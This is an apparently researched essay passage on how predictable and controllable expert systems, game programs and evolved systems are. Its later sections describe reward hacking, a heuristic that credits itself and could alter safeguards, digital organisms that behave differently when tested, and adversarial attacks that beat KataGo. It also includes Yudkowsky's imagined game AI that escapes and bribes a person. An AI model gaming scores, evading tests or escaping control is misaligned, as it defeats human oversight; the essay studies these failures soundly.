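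The formula treats each rule as separate evidence. Suppose one rule counts a fever as 0.5 in favour of an infection and another counts a fast pulse as 0.5. Together they give 0.75, even if the pulse is fast only because of the fever. Each rule might be sensible on its own, but the program would still be more confident than either rule writer intended. To prevent this, someone had to notice the connection and put both findings into one rule. The exact numbers seem to have mattered less. When the MYCIN team rounded the factors to a coarser scale, the recommended treatment seldom changed.

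### Judging advice when experts disagree

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the quality of MYCIN's advice by comparing it with people's prescriptions. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten past meningitis cases for variety and difficulty. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) each recommended a treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case.

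Eight specialists from other institutions then acted as judges. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation and rated the ten prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge thought it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by most judges, out of 10 | Cases where a treatable organism was missed |
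|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists (range of five) | 34–50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's score of 65% was well above the specialists' average of 55.5%, though it looks poor on its own. Nobody came near 100% because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four wanted penicillin with a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. They would have rejected the same prescription from any of the first four judges. The rate at which the judges accepted one another's recommendations would have been an even better comparison than the Stanford prescribers' scores.

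The best specialist received only two fewer acceptable ratings out of 80 than MYCIN, so the result does not show that MYCIN was better. The statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good. The doctors who had treated the patients also matched MYCIN in the number of cases that most judges accepted, though they tended to prescribe more drugs than needed.

Yu and colleagues had a second check, because the hospital had eventually identified the organisms. The two checks did not always agree. The faculty specialist with the lowest rating never missed a treatable organism, while the one with the highest rating missed one. The checks could disagree because a good prescription must also guard against other likely organisms and avoid needless side effects, and the judges took those things into account. Blind prediction contests in science are easier to judge because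 the organisers hold back a measured answer that settles who was right.

The study is a problem for the argument that nobody can evaluate a result without an expected answer. The eight judges often expected different answers, yet they could still rank the program against people. Hiding the prescribers' identities made the ranking more credible, and an earlier study of MYCIN had been hard to interpret partly because it did not do this. But a panel can show only that specialists find a program's advice as acceptable as other specialists' advice. If the whole profession is wrong about a drug, the panel will rate a program highly for repeating the mistake. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, so nobody learned whether patients did better with it.

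### XCON and the interaction of rules

The best-known commercial expert system did a job with clearer answers. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers assemble their own VAX-11/780 computers from about 420 components, so almost every order was different, and many lacked a necessary part. Employees called technical editors checked the orders and planned the assembly. Earlier attempts to automate this work had failed when John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program for it, called R1 at first and later XCON. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that a typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each.

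DEC valued XCON for the labour it saved, although the program discovered nothing. Its rules came from manuals and from DEC's own experts, who could have produced the same plans given enough time. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the saving at $25 million a year.

DEC tested XCON on 50 recent orders in late 1979. Six experts checked the plans and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details finer than the human editors worked out, and McDermott fixed them. People at DEC expected that XCON would soon get at least 90% of orders right. Between May and December 1980, however, its supervisors filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly a fifth of the reports were false alarms and another fifth came from errors in typed-in data, leaving about a quarter of all orders with a fault in the program or its component data. McDermott's explanation for the shortfall was that the 50 test orders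 were a tiny fraction of the possible ones. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University, gives an accuracy of 95–98% by 1986, after 80,000 orders.

Some of the trouble arose because XCON did what DEC had required. It added any missing parts to an order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. A factory manager complained in July 1980 that this made the plans useless for incomplete orders, about a fifth of the total, because the factory assembled whatever it could while someone contacted the customer.

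As the number of rules grew, the effect of adding another became harder to predict. When several rules applied at once, XCON generally used the one with the most specific conditions. Suppose one rule places a terminal interface in the first free slot, and a programmer later adds a rule for terminal interfaces in a nearly full cabinet. The new rule applies instead in those cases and may leave the cabinet in a state that nobody considered when writing some third rule. The older rules now apply in different circumstances, although nobody has edited them.

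This arrangement at first let McDermott's team add large new abilities with hardly any change to existing rules, but he found that piecemeal additions had made the program convoluted. When his team rewrote it in 1980, the number of rules fell from about 750 to 500, which surprised him, but by December it was 850. Polit, who worked at DEC, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that the number later reached 2,500. By 1987 it was 6,200. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of the rules changed every year and that the program was becoming more difficult to change. With 6,200 rules, there are about 19 million pairs, too many for anyone to check each one for conflicts.

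DEC responded by designing a new language for the rules. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, attributed much of the difficulty to rules whose purpose nobody had stated clearly. They proposed that programmers state each rule's purpose separately from its details, and also state how the program should choose between competing methods, since choices made by a hidden general policy are hard to predict.

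So a program made entirely of readable rules can still surprise the people who wrote them, much as the FORTRAN compiler surprised its makers. DEC could tolerate the surprises because XCON only produced plans. When XCON first went into use, the former technical editor for VAX-11/780 systems checked each plan before technicians built from it, and a mistake he missed would probably have led to a delay or a missing cable.

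### Did expert systems find anything new?

MYCIN and XCON fit Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. Meta-DENDRAL is a harder case for him. It grew out of DENDRAL, a Stanford project that began in 1965 and used mass spectra to work out the structure of molecules. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. To interpret the measurements, DENDRAL needed rules about which chemical bonds break, and chemists had to supply them. Meta-DENDRAL derived such rules from the spectra of molecules whose structure was already known:

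1. For each molecule, it listed the breaks that could explain the fragments in the spectrum.
2. It started from a very general rule about bonds breaking and added details of the surrounding atoms, keeping the versions that fitted the data better.
3. It merged overlapping rules and removed or narrowed those that predicted fragments the spectra did not contain.

Buchanan and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976. The program had already recovered rules that chemists knew for other compounds. It then produced rules for three groups of ketoandrostanes, a family of steroids, for which nobody had reported general rules. These results were novel by ordinary standards, and a chemist could read each rule and compare it with the spectra.

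It is less clear how much credit the program deserves. The people who reported the discovery had also built the program, chosen the compounds, supplied the terms it could use to describe a bond's surroundings, and ruled out the kinds of break they thought too implausible to consider. The rules summarised what happened in a small family of molecules but did not explain why. Samuel could fairly have said that people had supplied both the spectra and the terms in which the rules were expressed, but the chemists who supplied them did not know the rules beforehand.

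PROSPECTOR's reputation rests on weaker evidence. Researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, built it to judge how well a site matched geologists' descriptions of various kinds of ore deposit. According to the primary report, which Campbell, Hollister, Duda and Hart published in *Science* in 1982, a mining company had already explored Mount Tolman in Washington State and found molybdenum there. The researchers gave PROSPECTOR data from that exploration, the program marked further ground as promising, and later drilling found ore in part of it. Popular accounts overstate this result by crediting PROSPECTOR with discovering the deposit, which they sometimes value at $100 million.

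PROSPECTOR therefore helped to trace the extent of a known deposit, which is useful to a mining company but differs from finding one on an unexplored mountain. One site is also too few to tell how often the program would have marked barren ground as promising. No mine followed, so the $100 million remained an estimate.

Meta-DENDRAL is the better counterexample to the idea that rule-based systems never produce anything new, and also to the idea that new results are especially hard to control. Its builders fixed the form that every rule could take, whereas Douglas Lenat's later program Eurisko could rewrite its own rules. The worst likely outcome with Meta-DENDRAL was a false statement about steroids, which the next spectrum could disprove.

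### Advice outside the covered subject

Expert systems characteristically failed when a case fell outside the subject their rules covered. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, gave an example in his 1984 essay *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. He described to MYCIN a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, and the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the diarrhoea long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN had no rules for replacing lost fluid or for warning the doctor that its advice omitted this.

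XCON had similar gaps. Its first version laid out a computer's cabinets in a straight line regardless of the length of the customer's room, so it could not work out the exact length of some cables. The programmers knew about this gap and later filled it. A gap that nobody has noticed is more dangerous, because the program's output looks the same whether or not its rules cover the case.

MYCIN's narrow subject thus limited what it could discuss and also caused its mistake about cholera. The patient would have been saved because MYCIN only gave advice. As McCarthy noted, a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment as well. But Yu and colleagues hoped that MYCIN would help doctors with little experience of particular infections, and those doctors are the least likely to notice a bad recommendation about them. WHY and HOW let them examine MYCIN's reasoning, but they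 still needed to know enough medicine to see what was missing.

### When the system keeps learning

American law still favors software with the features that made MYCIN easy to supervise. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A system that learns patterns from thousands of scans usually has no rules that people can read. Its maker may also want to retrain it after hospitals have started using it, and testing one version does not show that the next will be safe.

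In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve such changes in advance. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends how a manufacturer should write a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device together with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

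Suppose a company sells an alarm for intensive care units and wants to reduce false alarms. Its plan could allow retraining on new patient data, provided that each new version detects at least as many real emergencies as before on a set of test cases. Neither the company nor the FDA can predict the numbers in the retrained model, and neither needs to. If the company wanted the alarm to predict emergencies an hour ahead, the plan would not cover the change and the company would have to go back to the FDA.

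This is a sensible way to treat unanticipated results, because the regulator approves limits and tests instead of particular outputs. But it depends heavily on the tests. XCON's 50 test orders were a poor guide to its first year in use, and test patients can mislead in the same way if they differ from a hospital's own patients. The manufacturer therefore has to keep monitoring the device's performance after each release.

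In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for harm that a learning system causes. On his account, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. The maker of a learning machine does not decide the rules it will follow, and the user cannot predict what it will learn. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility will not cover everything they do.

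Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people hold one another responsible in more ways than Matthias allowed. They can demand an explanation, compensation or a change of practice from someone who did not foresee or control the particular harm. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody expected.

Tigard's reply is persuasive where the operator could foresee the kind of harm. For example, a lift controller that learns from the traffic in a building might one night leave a passenger stuck between floors. The owner could not have predicted that particular stop, but anyone who installs a lift knows it may stop between floors, and can fit an emergency telephone and a brake that works whatever the controller does. An owner who left out the telephone can fairly be blamed for the passenger's long wait. Matthias's argument is stronger for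 a machine that can act in so many ways that nobody could have listed the kinds of harm beforehand. A court could still order the operator to pay, but it would be harder to say what the operator should have done differently, except leave the machine off.

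## Game-playing programs: unpredictable moves, predictable wins

The worst a checkers program can do is lose, so anyone who runs one knows in advance what harm it might do. Board games therefore separate the question of whether people can foresee a machine's choices from the question of whether they can keep it within limits. Wiener treated them as one question in his dispute with Samuel. The best game programs also play far better than any person, so some of their surprising moves are good ones that no expert would have found.

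### Samuel's checkers program

In a 1959 article in IBM's research journal, Samuel explained how his program worked. It could not examine every possibility. He estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. The program instead looked a few moves ahead and estimated who was winning:

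1. It generated the legal moves from the current position, the replies to each, and so on. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and went as far as twenty while captures were pending.
2. It scored each position it reached by adding up several measurements, such as its advantage in pieces, each multiplied by a weight.
3. It worked back from those scores, assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest.

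Suppose one move allows replies worth 9 and −5 to the program, and another allows replies worth 2 and 1. The program plays the second, because a sensible opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −5.

Samuel did not know the right weights, so he had the program adjust them. It compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead from its next turn. If the later score was higher, the measurements that had counted in its favour probably deserved more weight. In practice games, a version that kept adjusting its weights played a version with fixed weights. When the fixed version lost, it was given the other's weights. The program used 16 measurements at a time from a list of 38 and replaced the least useful.

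Samuel's program could work out how to pursue its goal, but he fixed the goal itself by not letting the program alter the weight for piece advantage. Otherwise it might have made its earlier and later scores agree perfectly by measuring something useless that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. If Samuel had reversed the sign of that weight, the program would have learned to give its pieces away more and more skilfully.

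Samuel supplied the measurements his checkers program used, but the weights it learned contradicted his assumptions about them. After 13 or 14 games in one series of tests, learning had reversed the signs of many measurements that had initially counted weaknesses as strengths or the reverse. Samuel wrote that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better than the person who had programmed it. His test results support a more modest claim of "better-than-average" play. After 28 games, one version still could not win with two kings against one in a corner.

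Popular accounts claimed much more after the program beat Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM described Nealey as one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. Schaeffer says the game was level until Nealey made an elementary blunder. Samuel praised one of his program's later moves as a masterstroke that made the win certain, but Schaeffer found that it gave Nealey a chance to draw. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight games against the two players contesting the world championship.

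### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Nobody had found a weighted sum like Samuel's that judged Go positions well. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo instead used neural networks, programs whose outputs depend on millions of numbers that training adjusts. Its policy network trained on about 30 million positions and learned to predict which move a strong human would play. Its value network trained on games AlphaGo played against itself and learned to estimate who would win from a given position.

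A tree search combined the two. It explored one line of play at a time, and at each of AlphaGo's turns it followed the move with the highest value of:

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average result of the lines already explored through that move, on a scale from −1 to 1. *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has visited the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried the move, and *c* is a constant.

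At first the search mostly tries moves that a human expert would consider. But the second part of the formula, an exploration bonus, shrinks for a move each time the search tries it and grows while the search tries others. With *c* set at 5, an untried move with a *P* of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 visits to the position and 0.5 after a million. If the move does well once tried, its *Q* keeps the search returning to it, however rarely a human would play it. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

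In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where convention favoured the third or fourth. David Silver, who led the research, said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, could not say whether the move was good or bad, and his co-host thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, said it was not a human move, and then called it beautiful. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) says people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

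AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1. A win does not prove that every move by the winner was good, as the game against Nealey shows, and experts can overrate or underrate a surprising move. AlphaGo's estimates could also be wrong. In the fourth game it responded badly to Lee's 78th move, but its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87, and Lee won.

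### Knowing who will win

Like Aguirre, Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that anyone who could predict a chess program's every move could play as well as it does. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win and would probably succeed. *Vingean uncertainty* means being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions while being fairly sure of their outcome. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write the story he had attempted about a greater-than-human mind.

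Chess ratings put a number on the confidence about the outcome. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A rating advantage of 200 points raises a player's expected score to 0.76, and an advantage of 800 points raises it to 0.99. So a player rated 800 points below an opponent can be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict the opponent's next move.

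A weak player can be as hard to predict as a strong one. Suppose an onlooker assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second machine picks moves at random with those probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but only Deep Blue is likely to win. When Deep Blue makes a move that looked poor, the onlooker should suspect that it is better than it looked, whereas the same move from the random machine is probably poor.

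*Cognitive uncontainability* is Yudkowsky's broader term for cases where people cannot imagine all of an agent's possible strategies. The agent does not have to be smarter than they are, because it may simply search options they seldom consider. Uncontainability also depends on the domain. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, a person can learn perfect play, so even a far more intelligent opponent can do no better than draw.

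In the strong form, an agent uses facts that people do not know, so they could not recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century, who would not know the physics that makes it cool a house. Move 37 was less alien, because Lee and the commentators knew every rule that made it work and had only failed to follow the consequences far enough.

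### A proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the point about Deep Blue into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

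The argument works only for people who predict unaided. If a chess program involves no chance, a spectator can predict every move by running a second copy of it, without becoming a better player. The proof shows that no unaided person can predict every action of a superintelligence exactly, but it does not show how many actions people would get wrong. Checkers players must capture when they can, so a beginner can predict a world champion's move with certainty when the champion has only one legal capture.

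The proof also doesn't rule out useful predictions about results. Yampolskiy says that people may still predict better than chance by statistical means, and the Elo formula is an example. His conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" therefore needs another premise, that some of the unpredicted actions could do harm. He supports this premise by pointing out that most ways to reach a desirable state of the world are themselves undesirable, many because of their side effects. This is a serious worry about a machine ordered to end a famine, but not about a Go program, because it can only place stones on a board.

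### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

People may also fail to predict a system that is no cleverer than they are, because they do not know what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer in that situation. They assume that the agent chooses the action its internal model of the world predicts will turn out best, and that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. They also assume that the model correctly predicts each action's effects in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. They then change the environment and ask which actions the observer can rule out.

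One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure reading. All of these patients would do well on A, but only half of them on B. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone this reading. It seems obvious that the AI will choose A. But the drug also gives the reading to the kinds of patient who previously lacked it, and nobody has seen how they would respond. For all the observer knows, the AI's model predicts that A would fail all of them and B would help them all. The smallest advantage that the AI could expect from A is:

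P(reading and good outcome on A) + P(reading and bad outcome on B) − 1

This gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which is negative, so the observer cannot rule out that the AI will prefer B. If 90% of the original patients had the reading, with the same success rates, the result would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could rule that out.

If the agent and the observer know that part of the environment has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any action. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, but they widen again if the observer is unsure what the agent is maximising. Past behaviour rules out nothing unless there is some known link between the agent's goal and the measured outcome.

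These results allow for every internal model that fits the observed behaviour, so an observer who can inspect the model, or who knows more about how the environment works, may do better. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a record of safe behaviour when a system moves to a new environment. Chess largely avoids the problem because every game has the same rules and goal.

### Why games are easy to control

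Samuel chose checkers because it has definite rules, a definite goal and a body of knowledge against which to test progress. He noted that many economically important problems lack definite rules. These features also make a checkers program easy to control. The programmer fixes the legal moves, so the program cannot invent a new kind of action. People may argue for years about a single move, but nobody disputes the final score. A bad move has no effect outside the game.

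The last of these protections depends on what people connect to the game. Wiener's war-game machine would have been harmless if nobody had given it the button. Yudkowsky also warns that every game runs on a physical computer. He imagines a tic-tac-toe player that uses its transistors as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. A program that represents only nine squares could not find such a plan, but a general-purpose system asked to play the same game might. Even within a game, some programs have raised their scores by exploiting faults in the scoring rule instead of playing as their makers intended.

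### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

Elo ratings come from past games, so they predict results well only when future opponents resemble past ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for different opponents for KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Much like AlphaGo, KataGo chooses moves with a policy, a value estimate and a tree search. The researchers trained another program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see the numbers inside it, and in the games it could only place stones or pass.

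The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, they trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

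The second adversary won 97% of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers judged KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because a 97% win rate would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, and the amateurs' wins over the adversary would put them higher still.

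People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. In those years of ordinary use, KataGo had not faced an opponent whose only aim was to find its worst mistake.

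Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun to include ring positions in its training. The researchers also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Each defence worked well against old attacks or made new ones more expensive, but newly trained adversaries beat them all:

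| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | Luring KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on further attacks | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
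| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The fall from 81% to 4% shows that more search can defeat a particular attack, but other attacks succeeded against programs that searched much more. Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs easily learn to defend against every version of the ring, whereas the trained programs learned to stop one version and then lost to the next. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust program.

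These defeats weaken the claim that people can predict a superhuman program's results even when they cannot predict its moves. The prediction that KataGo would win was reliable against ordinary opponents but badly wrong against an opponent trained to exploit it. KataGo made only legal moves even while losing, so its operator could still limit what it did but could not rely on it to play well. A similar weakness in a program that trades shares or drives a car could lose money or kill people.

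### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn to understand a surprising move and find similar ones themselves. Schut and colleagues tested this (a version of their work appeared in *PNAS* in 2025) with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for *concepts*, which they defined as units of knowledge that help to solve a task.

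The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared positions along the line of play that AlphaZero rated best with positions along lines it rejected. They then searched for candidate concepts, each a simple set of weights on those numbers that gave positions in the best line higher scores, or lower ones if the plan was to avoid something.

The next test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers showed examples of each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero and kept the concept only if that version then did better on new examples. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in AlphaZero's games explained them no better than patterns in human games did.

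Four grandmasters then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards | Puzzles in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
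| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, which brought a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king enough to justify a later queen sacrifice in one line of play. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, but solved two of four new ones after studying them.

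All four grandmasters improved, but the study was small. The percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, who improved by one puzzle. The puzzles in the last stage may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The researchers also selected concepts that another program could learn, so the results provide little evidence about the many candidates they discarded. Even with the concepts that remained, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

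## Unwanted solutions: systems that score well without doing the task

Researchers at the University of Freiburg used simulated evolution to train a program for an old Atari game in which the player clears one level after another. The program found a series of moves that finished the first level without starting the second. The screen blinked, the character wandered about, and the points kept rising. The program scored nearly a million, compared with a best of about 24,000 in earlier work. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this story and 31 others from people who run such experiments.

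The Freiburg program is an example of *reward hacking*, which some researchers call specification gaming: scoring well on the proxy without doing the intended task. AlphaGo found move 37 by trying many possibilities and favouring those with good results. A search like that will also favour any action it finds that exploits a fault in the scoring rule, because it selects only by score. This seldom matters in Go, since winning by the rules is what the players want, but in most other work the score is only a proxy for the intended result.

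### A circuit that relied on one chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described using artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip. Engineers can rewire this kind of chip by loading a new string of bits. Thompson used a corner with 100 cells, whose connections and functions depended on 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson supplied none. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task impossible.

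The search worked like this:

1. Thompson's computer generated 50 random strings of bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five bursts of each tone in random order, and recorded the average output voltage during each burst.
3. It gave each circuit a score.
4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from the current strings, favouring high scorers and changing two or three bits in each.

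The score was:

(1/10) × | *k*₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scored well if its output differed greatly between the tones, whichever tone produced the higher voltage. When the scoring constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ were both 1, a circuit that merely connected its input to its output earned a small score, and evolution got stuck on such circuits. Thompson adjusted the constants until these circuits scored zero.

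After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. When he investigated how it worked, he found that only about half of the cells had any path of wires to the output. But when he held cells at a constant value one at a time, he found that the circuit needed a few of the cells with no such path. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit also worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that chip.

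This was a success for Thompson, because he wanted evolution to use any physical behaviour of the silicon. A manufacturer who wanted a million copies would have rejected the design. The score measured performance on one chip in one room, so selection did not favour circuits that also worked elsewhere.

### Eurisko's fleets and its self-promoting rule

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could write new ones. In 1981 Lenat, then at Stanford, used it to enter a national tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships. George Johnson explained in his account for the Alicia Patterson Foundation that a program that tried every possible fleet would have spent most of its time on nonsense. Eurisko instead used the results of simulated battles to develop rules about which designs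 were worth trying.

Eurisko won easily with a swarm of cheap ships that hardly moved. Accounts disagree about whether the ships had heavy armour or almost none. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982. One of its tactics that year was to have damaged ships sink themselves so they would not slow the rest of the fleet. The organisers then said they would end the tournament if Eurisko won a third time, and Lenat withdrew the program. Lenat credited himself with 60% of the first win, which is a reason to be wary of stories in which the program did everything.

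Eurisko's fleets broke no rule, but the organisers objected because they had meant the rules to produce something like a believable space battle. The rules did not do that against an opponent that followed them literally. For example, a real admiral could not have used the design that sank its own crews.

In the other well-known Eurisko story, a heuristic exploited the program's internal scoring. Eurisko gave each heuristic a worth, raised the worth of heuristics that led to valuable discoveries, and used those heuristics more often. One new heuristic quickly rose almost to the top. Lenat found that it looked for valuable discoveries made by other heuristics and added its own name to the list of discoverers. He and John Seely Brown reported in 1984 that this kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter any safeguard written in the same code. They eventually put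 a small part of the program where no heuristic could change it. Samuel had taken a similar precaution in his checkers program by fixing the weight for piece advantage.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

In another case from Lehman and colleagues, a safety measure led to the behaviour that defeated it. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computer time. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster, so they copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate, without the complication of their getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how quickly the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

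The organisms' speed stayed constant for a while, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, so a mutant that copied itself quickly but stopped when it received those inputs would pass. No organism had to understand that it was in a test, because the system deleted the fast mutants that kept copying during tests and left the ones that stopped to multiply.

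Ofria changed the test so that its inputs were as random as those in the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose because some organisms performed the useful tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test and could still gain speed afterwards. Finally, he tracked the copying rate along each line of descent in the main environment, without a separate test, and deleted any organism as soon as it would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

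A company that keeps only the AI models that pass a safety test is also selecting, though from far fewer candidates. If the test differs from normal use in any way, some of the models the company keeps may behave well only in the test.

### Why a longer search finds more loopholes

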